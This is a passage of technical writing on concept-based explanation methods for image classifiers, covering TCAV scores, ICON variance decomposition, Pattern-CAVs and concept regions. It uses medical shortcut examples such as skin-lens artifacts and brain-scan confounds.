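Even a mild imbalance produced a TCAV score well above the neutral 0.5 for a colour with no effect. The scores also barely distinguished moderate from strong reliance on colour. Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern when they pasted objects into photographs of rooms, where an object with a true effect of 0.13 had a TCAV score of 0.72.

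*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (Tong and Kagal, 2020) tested whether TCAV scores follow the degree of bias in networks that distinguish doctors from nurses. Tong and Kagal trained five networks on data with different proportions of men and women. For the network trained on balanced data, the TCAV scores for the doctor class were 89% for "men" and 82% for "women". They used pictures of each gender as the counterexamples for the other, so the two concept directions should be nearly opposite, and it is hard to see how moving along both could raise the network's output for "doctor".

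They also measured bias by the gap between the scores for men and women. This gap was 37.5 points for a network whose accuracy differed between the genders by 3.7 points, and 34.5 points for one whose accuracy differed by 25.9. TCAV detected bias in the most one-sided networks, but a developer could not have used it to tell which network was more biased.

Each TCAV score also applies to only one layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that CAVs from two layers generally affect the output differently, even when fitted to the same examples. The paper recommends testing several layers. It also warns that when a CAV overlaps with another concept's direction, its TCAV score includes the other concept's effect without any sign that it does.

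### Counting shared variance once

These false positives all occur because a probe or a CAV examines one concept at a time. Suppose one unit in a brain-scan network tracks only the patient's sex. Suppose also that sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the auditing dataset, the set of labelled examples on which researchers examine the trained network. Income alone then explains 36% of the unit's variance, because the share of variance that one variable explains in another is the square of their correlation ($0.6^2 = 0.36$). But sex explains all of the unit's variance, so income adds nothing once sex is known.

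A method that scores each concept separately would credit sex with 100% and income with 36%, which makes 136% in total. Statisticians have several ways of dividing the shared part:

| Rule | Sex | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each concept alone | 100% | 36% | 136% |
| Count only what each adds to the other | 64% | 0% | 64% |
| Enter income, then sex | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| Enter sex, then income | 100% | 0% | 100% |
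| Average the two orders (Shapley value) | 82% | 18% | 100% |

The answer here is right only if sex is entered before income, and a developer would not know that in advance. The data alone do not determine how to divide variance that two variables share, so every method needs a rule for dividing it.

### How ICON divides a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that examines all the concepts together. ICON, short for Independent Canonical Concepts, estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis, and how much none of them explains.

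The method starts from two tables with one row per image. The table $H$ contains the layer's activations, with one column per neuron. The table $C'$ contains the concept labels, with one column per concept and an extra column or columns for the outcome the network predicts. Including the outcome means that a concept which merely accompanies the disease has to compete with the disease itself. After scaling every column to the same mean and variance, the method takes these steps:

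1. **Find a matching pair of patterns.** Partial least squares chooses a set of weights $u$ for the neurons and a set of weights $v$ for the concepts. It chooses them so that the weighted sum of the activations, $Hu$, and the weighted sum of the concepts, $C'v$, have the largest possible covariance, with both sets of weights scaled to length 1.
2. **Subtract it and repeat.** The method removes from each table what its own pattern explains, then looks for the next pair in what remains. The patterns it finds within each table are uncorrelated with one another. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
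3. **Divide each activation pattern among the concepts.** The method ranks the concepts by their squared weights in $v$ and enters them into a regression in that order. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it adds to the concepts before it. Statisticians call this a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares.
4. **Add up the credit.** The method scales each pattern by how much of the layer's variance it represents and adds up each concept's credit over all the patterns. Whatever is left over is the unexplained share.

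In symbols, the importance of concept $k$ in a layer is

$$\text{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\lVert \gamma_i \rVert^2 \, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\text{Var}(H)}, \qquad \sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

Here $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly pattern $i$ appears in each neuron, $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the additional variance that concept $k$ explains when the concepts are added in sequence, and $\sigma^2$ is the share of variance left unexplained.

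In the example of sex and income, the concept weights are proportional to each variable's correlation with the unit, which is 1 for sex and 0.6 for income. Squared and scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.74 and 0.26. The method uses these values only to decide the order of the concepts. Sex goes first and explains all of the unit's variation, so income gets no credit. Using the values as the final answer would give income about a quarter of the credit.

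The shares in each layer add up to 1, so a developer can follow a concept from the early layers to the prediction. If a concept has a share in the early layers but none near the end, the network encodes it but apparently does not use it.

### Simulated images with a known answer

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple artificial images from a known set of causes. They created 100 concepts, of which 15 influenced the image. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, but 60 of them had a correlation of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks in six scenarios, ranging from one where the label depended only on shortcuts to one where it depended mainly on a valid signal. They calculated each concept's true importance from how much a layer's activations varied with that concept after averaging over everything else.

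They then gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 images and 30 concepts. Error is the fraction of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts. ICON's error was 0.34 in the third-to-last layer and 0.22 in the second-to-last, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative in each layer. For the network's final score, ICON's error was 0.15, slightly worse than the 0.14 of partial $R^2$, which counts only what each concept adds beyond all the others. Ordinary regression works well there because the final score is a single number.

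ICON's advantage came mostly from being less affected by correlations between concepts. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to unimportant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON also needed only about 250 images for its error to level off, whereas partial $R^2$ needed about 5,000 to do as well in the second-to-last layer. This difference matters in medicine because few medical datasets have concept labels for thousands of images.

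The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs. Their scores are not shares of variance, so part of their measured error comes from the difference in scale, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. ICON still misallocated more than a fifth of the importance in the second-to-last layer, so its shares are only estimates.

### A skin classifier that never saw the artifact

The second experiment used the ISIC2019 skin images and a controlled artifact, the black circle of a microscope lens. Rane and colleagues removed the images that already contained such a circle, then trained ten VGG16 networks with the circle inserted into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. They compared ICON with linear probes, the usual classifier-based CAV, and a signal-based CAV, which uses the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

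The test for false positives used the network trained without circles, on datasets in which the correlation between circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never encountered the circle in training, so a method should give the circle no importance in the layers near the prediction, however strong the correlation. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers on every dataset. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation and reached 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. The scores for both kinds of CAV stayed high and fluctuated without a clear trend.

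They repeated the test with an inserted timestamp that none of the networks had seen in training, using a network trained with circles in 40% of melanoma images. The timestamp's correlation with the circle rose from 0.32 to 0.95. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%. The signal-based CAV gave it about 9%, and the classifier-based CAV's figure varied between 0.5% and 11% across datasets.

Both tests assume that a network cannot rely on something absent from its training data. This is reasonable, but an unfamiliar black circle can still affect a prediction, for example by covering part of the lesion. Its true importance may therefore be small rather than exactly zero.

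ICON also detected the shortcut when it was present. On a single auditing dataset, the circle's share of the explained variance in the final scores rose from about 0% for the network trained without circles to 43% for the one trained with them in 90% of melanoma images. In the early layers, both the network trained without circles and the one trained with 40% circles encoded the circle, because it was in the images. The first network filtered it out over the last few layers, while the second carried it through to the prediction.

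A concept can have a high share but only a small effect on accuracy. With the circles, the network with the 43% share was only 7.0 percentage points more accurate on its own biased test images than on clean ones. That comparison probably understates the danger, because the circles appeared only on melanomas, where they helped. Pahde and colleagues measured much larger losses when they inserted an artifact into images of every class.

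### Brain scans with an unknown answer

In the third experiment, Rane and colleagues used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They labelled 30 concepts, including age, sex, income, blood pressure and scanner settings, and did not know beforehand which mattered.

One network distinguished people who binge drink at least weekly from people who never do with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the network's final score to sex, more than to any other concept. Once sex was known, binge drinking explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave substantial scores to drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction, so it did not show whether the network had detected a faint effect of drinking on the brain.

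The researchers then trained a new network on data in which binge drinking and sex did not correlate. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so most of the apparent signal had depended on sex. This supports ICON's result but does not quite confirm it, because the new network shows what can be predicted from the data, and the first network may have made its predictions differently. The accuracy was also above chance, which could reflect a weak signal from drinking or another shortcut.

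The other network estimated a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope to use the gap between estimated and actual age as a sign of disease, so a shortcut could make healthy people seem to have aged prematurely. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimates to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together. The probe ranked employment status, sex, reaction time, household income and blood pressure highly, and several of these correlate with age.

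To find out which method was right, Rane and colleagues ran two checks on the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight distinct concepts in all.

- **Breaking the correlation with age.** They drew two groups of people with the same spread of ages. In one group, the concept kept its usual correlation with age, and in the other they reduced the correlation to nearly zero. A network that used the concept as a stand-in for age should make larger errors in the second group. For the six concepts where they could form such groups, the average error differed by at most 0.069 years, which was not statistically significant.
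- **Looking for leftover dependence.** They used age and the other seven concepts to predict both the network's estimate and the concept in question. They then tested whether the errors of these two predictions correlated, which would mean that the concept carried extra information about the estimate. It did for the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking, the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age.

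The checks count against the probe, but they support ICON less strongly than they seem to. Employment status, the probe's top concept, was one of the two concepts for which the researchers could not form the groups, because some age bands contained, for example, no retired people. Blood pressure, which was in both methods' top five, narrowly missed the threshold in the second check (p = 0.0065, against a limit of 0.00625). Like ICON, that check measures what a concept adds once the others are known, so some agreement between them was likely.

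About 22% of the variance in the age estimates remained unexplained. Doctors are interested in the part of the estimate that actual age does not explain, and ICON revealed very little about what that part contains.

### What ICON can miss

ICON's rule for shared variance favours the strongest variable, which reduces false positives but can hide a weaker shortcut that is real. Suppose a unit's value is the patient's income plus twice their sex, with both variables on the same scale. If sex and income were uncorrelated, sex would explain 80% of the unit's variance and income 20%. With a correlation of 0.6, ICON would attribute 91% to sex and 9% to income. With a correlation of 0.95, it would attribute about 1% to income, although the unit depends on income as much as before.

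The order also becomes fragile. At a correlation of 0.95, the two variables have almost equal weights, so in a noisy layer with a few hundred images, chance could put income first and give it about 96% of the credit. A developer can see from the weights, but not from the final shares, that the two concepts share most of their variance.

The experiments barely test for this. In the simulation, the 15 concepts that influenced the image were independent of one another, and the other concepts that correlated with them had no importance. In the skin experiment, Rane and colleagues used the datasets with high correlations to test for artifacts the network had not learned. When the network had learned the artifact, they measured its share on a dataset where it correlated with melanoma at only 0.30. The correlation may be much stronger in a developer's own data, as it is for the coloured patches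 in the ISIC archive, and much of the shortcut's importance could then be attributed to the diagnosis.

ICON shares two limitations with probes and CAVs. It assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, so it may underestimate how much variance a nonlinearly encoded concept explains. It also cannot discover unlabelled concepts. In both cases, the missing variance ends up in the unexplained share, and ICON cannot distinguish between the two causes.

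The unexplained share was large in the skin networks whether or not they had a shortcut, although a large share is supposed to be a sign that the list of concepts is inadequate. It was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. For the final scores, it was about 55% in the clean network and about 42% in the network trained with circles in 40% of melanoma images. The second figure was lower because the circle, which was the shortcut, was on the list. If nobody had labelled the circle, its share would have been split between the diagnosis and the unexplained remainder, and the developer might not have noticed the shortcut.

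Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with a targeted test, such as one on data where the correlation no longer holds. ICON only observes correlations in the auditing dataset, and it is still not known under what conditions its shares reflect causes.

### The choice of auditing data and concepts

The auditing dataset affects the explanation even when the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two collections of labelled photographs to explain one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They fitted CAVs for the same 32 concepts to each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08.

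Other methods were just as sensitive to the choice of collection. When the researchers used each collection to label what individual neurons responded to, 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other. In a simple model that explained predictions as weighted sums of concepts, "dog" was important for recognising cornfields with one collection but not with the other. Dogs appeared in 12% of the images in the first collection and 0.5% in the second, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences caused the explanations to disagree.

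One recommendation is to audit with data that resembles the training data. But such data also contains the correlation between artifact and diagnosis, which is a drawback when looking for shortcuts. Data from another hospital might lack that correlation but could change what the CAVs represent. A developer who can do so would do best to audit with both datasets and distrust a concept that matters in only one of them.

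Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined whether a network could plausibly use the concepts to make its prediction. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They trained linear models to recognise the concepts and scored the models on a scale adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for the species. In one explanation of "bathroom", all five of the main concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to learn than "bathroom".

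The network may therefore recognise these classes by other means, and the concepts may simply occur alongside them. This argument is weaker for artifacts, because a timestamp or a black circle is probably easier to learn than a disease, which makes it a likely shortcut. The argument applies more to the subtle medical signs on a concept list, which may look unimportant because the network never learned them, or important because they occur alongside something simpler.

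People identify concepts less completely and more slowly when an explanation includes more of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then use the explanation to predict the network's answer. With 8 concepts, participants found 72% of those present and took about 17 seconds per image. With 32, they found 57% and took 46 seconds. They predicted the network's answer correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, compared with 60% when they saw only example images.

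When participants chose how long an explanation should be, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, which is based on this preference rather than on a sharp drop in performance. Specialists looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

Rane and colleagues, by contrast, recommend giving ICON every labelled concept available, since a longer list is more likely to include the shortcut. In their simulation, ICON's error in the second-to-last layer stayed near 0.20 as the list grew from 5 to 100 concepts, while every other method's error rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) describes another method that tolerates long lists, which still ranked the relevant concepts highly with 50 irrelevant ones added.

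The two recommendations are compatible if the method examines many concepts but shows the person only a few. In their charts, Rane and colleagues name only the concepts that reach 5% in at least one layer. This keeps the charts readable, but a concept can fall below the limit and still affect the prediction. The scan date accounted for only 0.4% of the variance in the age estimates, but it was one of the three concepts for which they found a real dependence.

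## Estimating the direction that represents an artifact

The term CAV can mean either the direction that best separates images with the artifact from images without it, or the direction in which an image's activation moves when someone adds the artifact to the image. TCAV needs the second direction because it tests how the class score changes as the artifact increases. Methods that correct a network by suppressing an artifact also need it. But researchers usually fit a CAV with a linear classifier, which gives the first direction.

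An example with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose neuron one responds to rulers and skin tone, and neuron two responds only to skin tone. Skin tone is unrelated to rulers, so it is noise here. Adding a ruler raises neuron one's activation by 1 and does not affect neuron two, so the true direction for rulers is (1, 0).

| Image | Skin tone | Neuron one | Neuron two | Neuron one minus neuron two |
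|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No ruler | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ruler | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruler | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Neuron one alone cannot identify the rulers, because its value is 2 for both an image with a ruler and an image without one. Subtracting neuron two's value from neuron one's cancels the skin tone and separates the images perfectly. The best separator is therefore (1, -1), which is 45 degrees from the true direction.

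This kind of error can lead to a false conclusion about a shortcut. Suppose the melanoma score rises with neuron two and does not depend on neuron one, so its gradient is (0, 1). Rulers then have no effect on the score, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is correctly 0. Along the CAV (1, -1), however, the sensitivity is -1 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which would suggest that rulers consistently lower the melanoma score. Balancing the examples would not correct this CAV because, unlike the misleading CAV for green bars, it does not come from a correlation in them.

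### Predicting the activation from the label

Write $a_i$ for the activation of image $i$, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the image contains the artifact and 0 if it does not. A classifier CAV comes from predicting the label from the activation. Ridge regression, one of several linear methods in use, chooses the direction $h$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (t_i - h \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2$$

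The last term keeps the weights small. The support vector machine, the most common choice, uses a different measure of error but is also fitted to separate the classes as well as possible.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, turn the problem around and predict the activation from the label. They choose $h$ and a list of constants $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i h - b \rVert^2$$

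The solution is the Pattern-CAV:

$$h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{n \sigma_t^2} \sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(t_i - \bar{t}) = \bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels, and a bar means an average. For yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the average activation with the artifact minus the average activation without it. In the table, these averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), so their difference is (1, 0), the true direction. The approach comes from brain imaging, where researchers had found that a linear classifier's weights reflect noise as well as signal.

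Scale also affects the two kinds of CAV differently. If neuron one's values were ten times larger, adding a ruler would raise them by 10, and the Pattern-CAV would become (10, 0). The classifier's weight on neuron one would fall to a tenth of its previous value, so its CAV would become (0.1, -1), about 84 degrees from the true direction. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip it.

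### Tests with inserted artifacts

Pahde and colleagues compared the two estimators on three datasets. They inserted a timestamp into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, and they brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. The third dataset contained computer-generated birds whose class depended on a single body part. For each test image, they took the difference between the activations with and without the artifact or body part as the true direction. They then averaged the cosine similarity between this direction and the CAV over all the images.

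The Pattern-CAV aligned better with the true direction than the classifier CAV did in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, on all three datasets. As expected, the classifier CAV was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

This comparison somewhat favours the Pattern-CAV, because both it and the standard are differences between activations with and without the concept. But TCAV assumes the same definition of a concept direction, so the standard is appropriate for TCAV. The birds also allowed a more independent test. Each network had to use the body part that defined a class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5 for a VGG16, an EfficientNet-B0 and a ResNet18, while classifier CAVs did so only for the ResNet18. Most of the classifier CAVs had an accuracy above 0.9 on new images,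 so this problem could not be detected from their accuracy.

### How close the estimates come on skin images

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured CAV alignment for bright lamp reflections, a natural artifact in ISIC2019. They fitted the CAVs for a ResNet18 on two kinds of data. Each generated pair consisted of a clean image and the same image with reflections pasted on, while the ordinary subsets were existing images with and without the artifact. They did the same for a green box in pictures of artificial birds. The table shows the average cosine similarity between each CAV and the actual change in activation when they added the artifact.

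| Artifact | Examples | Pattern-CAV | Classifier CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in ISIC2019 | Generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection in ISIC2019 | Ordinary subsets | 0.469 | 0.328 |
| Green box in bird pictures | Generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box in bird pictures | Ordinary subsets | 0.563 | 0.042 |

A Pattern-CAV fitted to ordinary images was more accurate than a classifier CAV fitted to generated pairs, so a developer can improve the direction without editing any images. But even the best result for reflections, 0.617, corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees, compared with about 70 degrees for the classifier CAV on the same pairs.

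Part of the remaining error on ordinary images probably comes from correlations between the artifact and other features. Reflections in ISIC2019 occur mainly with benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth, so images with and without reflections also differ in the lesions they show. The Pattern-CAV includes any such difference. In the two-neuron example, if skin tone were 1 higher on average in the images with rulers, the Pattern-CAV would become (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the true direction. The proof that noise does not affect a Pattern-CAV does not cover this case, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the artifact.

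Rane and colleagues tested a signal-based CAV, which is also a difference between averages. It gave importance to a timestamp that happened to appear with the black circle, possibly because of the same weakness.

Generated pairs avoid such correlations, but the pasted artifact can cover other features in the image. The green box often covered the bird's beak, so the change in activation also reflected the missing beak. Bareeva and colleagues expected this effect to shrink over a large set of pairs. It would shrink less for an artifact that always covers the same feature.

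A single direction may also be too simple to represent an artifact, because the same artifact seems to move different images in different directions. With generated pairs, the Pattern-CAV is the average of the changes in the individual images, so another single direction probably wouldn't align with those changes much better.

An accurate direction can still represent features other than the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues took their best CAV for reflections and calculated how far clean images lay along it. Clean images should all have had about the same value if the direction represented only reflections, but their values varied considerably, and images with pale skin or white patches scored high. These features may matter for the diagnosis, so suppressing the direction could remove useful information along with the reflections.

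### Few, mislabelled or badly chosen examples

A developer who has just discovered an artifact may have only a few labelled images of it. Pahde and colleagues found that the Pattern-CAV stayed more accurate than the classifier CAVs as they reduced the number of timestamp images used to fit each CAV. They also mislabelled a growing share of clean images as containing the timestamp. This quickly made the classifier CAVs less accurate, while the Pattern-CAV remained close to the true direction.

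Averaging explains the second result. If 20% of the images labelled "ruler" are randomly chosen images without rulers, their average moves a fifth of the way toward the average of the clean images. The difference between the averages becomes shorter but points in the same direction. In practice, however, labelling errors are seldom random. If an annotator mistook white hairs for ruler markings, the Pattern-CAV would partly represent hair.

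The choice of images without the concept also affects the result. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, and for three artifacts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. They used 70 images per concept. With random skin images as the negative examples, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were 50% to 65% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Some of these random images probably contained the concept. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%.

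Accuracy for the three artifacts was between 80% and 90%. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the artifacts are simpler than the clinical concepts. Comparing TCAV scores for a ruler and for irregular streaks would therefore mean comparing a fairly reliable concept with one that the classifier can barely detect. A low score for the streaks might only mean that the CAV represents them badly.

### Ranking images to find more of the artifact

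A CAV can help a developer find other images with the same artifact. In their experiments on the four medical datasets, Pahde and colleagues gave every image a bias score, $s = h \cdot a(x)$, which measures how far the image's activation lies along the CAV. A person then inspects the images from the highest score down. This task depends on separating images that have the artifact from those that don't, so they used classifier CAVs, which do this better than Pattern-CAVs.

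They measured the ranking by its AUC (also written AUROC) and its average precision, which reflects what a person would see while working down the list. For each image that contains the artifact, one calculates the share of images up to and including that one that contain it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Both measures are 1 for a perfect ranking. The table gives the results for two artifacts at four depths of a VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers.

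| Convolutional layer | Pacemaker: AUC | Pacemaker: average precision | Timestamp: AUC | Timestamp: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

For pacemakers, the choice of layer determines whether the list is useful or nearly useless. With an average precision of 0.16, roughly five of every six images a person opened would be false alarms, while with 0.87, most would contain a pacemaker.

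For timestamps, the last layer has an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. This can happen when the artifact is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images have a timestamp, and the ranking puts 20 clean images first, then all 20 images with timestamps, then the other clean images. Each image with a timestamp ranks above 98% of the clean ones, so the AUC is 0.98. But the average precision is only 0.32, and a person who checked only the first 20 images would find no timestamps. Average precision, or the number of the first hundred images that contain the artifact, is therefore more useful to a developer.

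No depth was best for every artifact and network. Average precision for timestamps was highest at the earliest of the four layers in the VGG16, but at the third of the four blocks in a ResNet50, where it reached 0.96. Rulers and band-aids were easy to find at every depth in both networks. In a vision transformer, Pahde and colleagues tested only the last layer, where the average precision for pacemakers was 0.47. Choosing a layer by its average precision also requires reliably labeled images, which a developer may not have at the start.

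The CAVs usually ranked images better than the best single neuron did. The advantage was largest for the brightness shift, where the CAVs in the VGG16 had an average precision of at least 0.97 and the best single neurons had between 0.04 and 0.47. One exception was in the last convolutional layer of the VGG16, where a single neuron detected timestamps with an average precision of 0.83, almost twice that of the CAV.

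Some apparent false alarms were labelling errors. When Pahde and colleagues looked at high-scoring images without a ruler or pacemaker label, they found artifacts that the annotators had missed. One high-scoring image contained barely visible skin-marker ink. Missing labels like these make the measured precision too low and put images with the artifact among the negative examples for the CAV.

The researchers therefore propose repeating the process until the labels stop changing. In each round, a person inspects the highest-scoring images without an artifact label, corrects the labels, and refits the CAV. This saves a lot of work, but it can miss variants of the artifact that differ from the first examples. If all the labelled rulers were white, for instance, a transparent ruler might score too low for anyone to inspect it.

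### Why the answer changes with the layer

Nicolson and colleagues based their advice to test several layers on a precise definition of consistency. Let $f$ be the part of the network that converts activations in an earlier layer into activations in a later one. Two CAVs, $v_1$ and $v_2$, are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

For the CAVs in two layers to be consistent, a step along the first CAV must produce the same step in the later layer for every image. Neural networks generally don't behave this way. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so raising a value from -3 to -2 changes nothing, while raising it from 2 to 3 raises the output by 1. Nicolson and colleagues proved that consistent CAVs can exist only if $f$ is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with each step of $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network.

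They then searched for a consistent pair in a ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs. They took the CAV for "striped" in one layer and adjusted the direction in the next to match its effect as closely as possible, but an error remained. The error was larger for ordinary "striped" CAVs, and larger still for CAVs fitted to random images.

The inconsistency can reverse a TCAV result. In a network trained on simple coloured shapes, the TCAV scores for crosses indicated a positive influence on one class in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Classifiers could recognise the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, so accuracy was no basis for preferring either result.

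To measure how often this happens, Nicolson and colleagues calculated the share $p$ of layers in which the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is $|2(p - 0.5)|$, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. The average score was 0.841 for the coloured shapes and 0.868 for the photographs. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of cases for the shapes and 2.1% for the photographs. But the score was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. A developer who tests only one layer will usually get the same result as the majority of layers, but cannot tell from that test whether the other layers agree.

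### When a CAV also represents a position

A convolutional layer computes the same features at every position of a grid over the image. A CAV fitted to all the feature values has separate weights for each position. If the timestamps in the example images are all in the lower left corner, the CAV may represent "timestamp in the lower left corner" and respond weakly to timestamps elsewhere.

Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting CAVs to examples with the concept on only one side. The CAVs had large weights on that side and weights near zero on the other, so that other half of the image had little effect on the TCAV score. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the score was high for stripes on the left, but the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from that of random CAVs.

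They recommend plotting the size of the weights at each position. For a ruler, which can appear anywhere, the sizes should be about equal. For dark corners, the largest weights should lie in the corners. Pahde and colleagues instead kept only each feature's highest value across all positions, so their CAVs cannot represent an artifact that is defined by its position.

### Regions instead of directions

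All of these methods assume that a straight boundary can separate activations with the artifact from activations without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training does not require a network to arrange concepts this way. It only requires the last layer to separate the classes with straight boundaries. Suppose a network places tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, in that order. A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, but no straight line can separate the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the other two. A Pattern-CAV also fails here, because both groups have their average at the centre of the square, so the difference between the averages is zero.

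Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region, which can have a curved boundary or several separate parts. The region depends on a function $\kappa$ that is large when two activations are close together. The density of a concept at a point $a$ is

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^+) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_i^-)$$

where $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the activations of $N$ examples with the concept and $N$ without it. The density is positive where examples with the concept predominate. In practice, a support vector machine with the same function $\kappa$ draws the boundary, which avoids comparing each new image with every example. The TCAR score for a class is the share of its images whose activations fall inside the region.

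One test of the method used a network that classifies single heartbeats in ECG recordings as normal or abnormal, with four types of abnormal heartbeat as the concepts. The TCAR scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual share of heartbeats of each type in each class, compared with 0.74 for TCAV. Each correlation is based on only eight pairs of numbers, because there are two classes and four concepts. For a network that distinguishes 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, the correlations were 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV.

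These results show that regions describe more accurately where a concept is present, but not that the network uses the concept. If 41% of benign images have a coloured patch and the network encodes patches accurately, the TCAR score for patches in that class will be about 0.41, even if the patches don't affect its diagnosis. TCAV is meant to measure a concept's effect on the class score, which can differ from how common the concept is. A region could therefore help developers find images with an artifact, but they would need another test to establish whether the network uses it as a shortcut.

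A region also provides no single direction along which to test or correct the network, because the perpendicular to a curved boundary changes from point to point. The artifacts in the medical experiments of Pahde and colleagues may seldom require a curved boundary. With a well-chosen layer, a straight boundary ranked images with an AUC of at least 0.97 for all six artifacts they tested in the VGG16 and the ResNet50. Even Crabbé and van der Schaar used straight boundaries in their medical case study to recognise five grades of prostate cancer from a network's activations, with 90% to 100% accuracy.

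## Artifacts and valid medical features that share a representation

The CAV for lamp reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, so researchers would call it entangled. They use this word for three problems: two concepts occur together in the data, their directions overlap inside the network, or a single concept is valid evidence for one class and a shortcut for another. Each problem can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

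### Three problems with one name

Two concepts that often occur in the same images can have similar CAVs even if the network represents them in perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a ruler raises only the first by 1 while hair raises only the second by 1. The network then represents rulers as (1, 0) and hair as (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Suppose also that half the images contain a ruler, and that hair appears in 80% of these and in 20% of the others. The average activations with and without a ruler differ by 1 in the first number and by 0.6 in the second, so the Pattern-CAV for rulers is (1, 0.6). The same calculation gives (0.6, 1) for hair. These two CAVs have a cosine similarity of 0.88.

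An artifact and a medical feature can overlap inside the network even if they never appear in the same photograph. For example, a neuron that detects bright spots will respond to both a lamp reflection and a white patch of skin. Balancing the example images would correct the CAVs for rulers and hair, but it would not remove this overlap.

The third problem involves only one concept, so there is no second direction to separate it from. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of stripes, which help to tell a zebra from a horse but are a shortcut if a network recognises horses by striped hurdles. A medical equivalent would be a network that reports both medical devices and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain should affect the output for devices but not the output for collapsed lungs. This would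 be true even if drains were equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung and the drain's direction were perpendicular to all others. Erasing drains from the activations would impair the output for devices, so the correction has to depend on the class.

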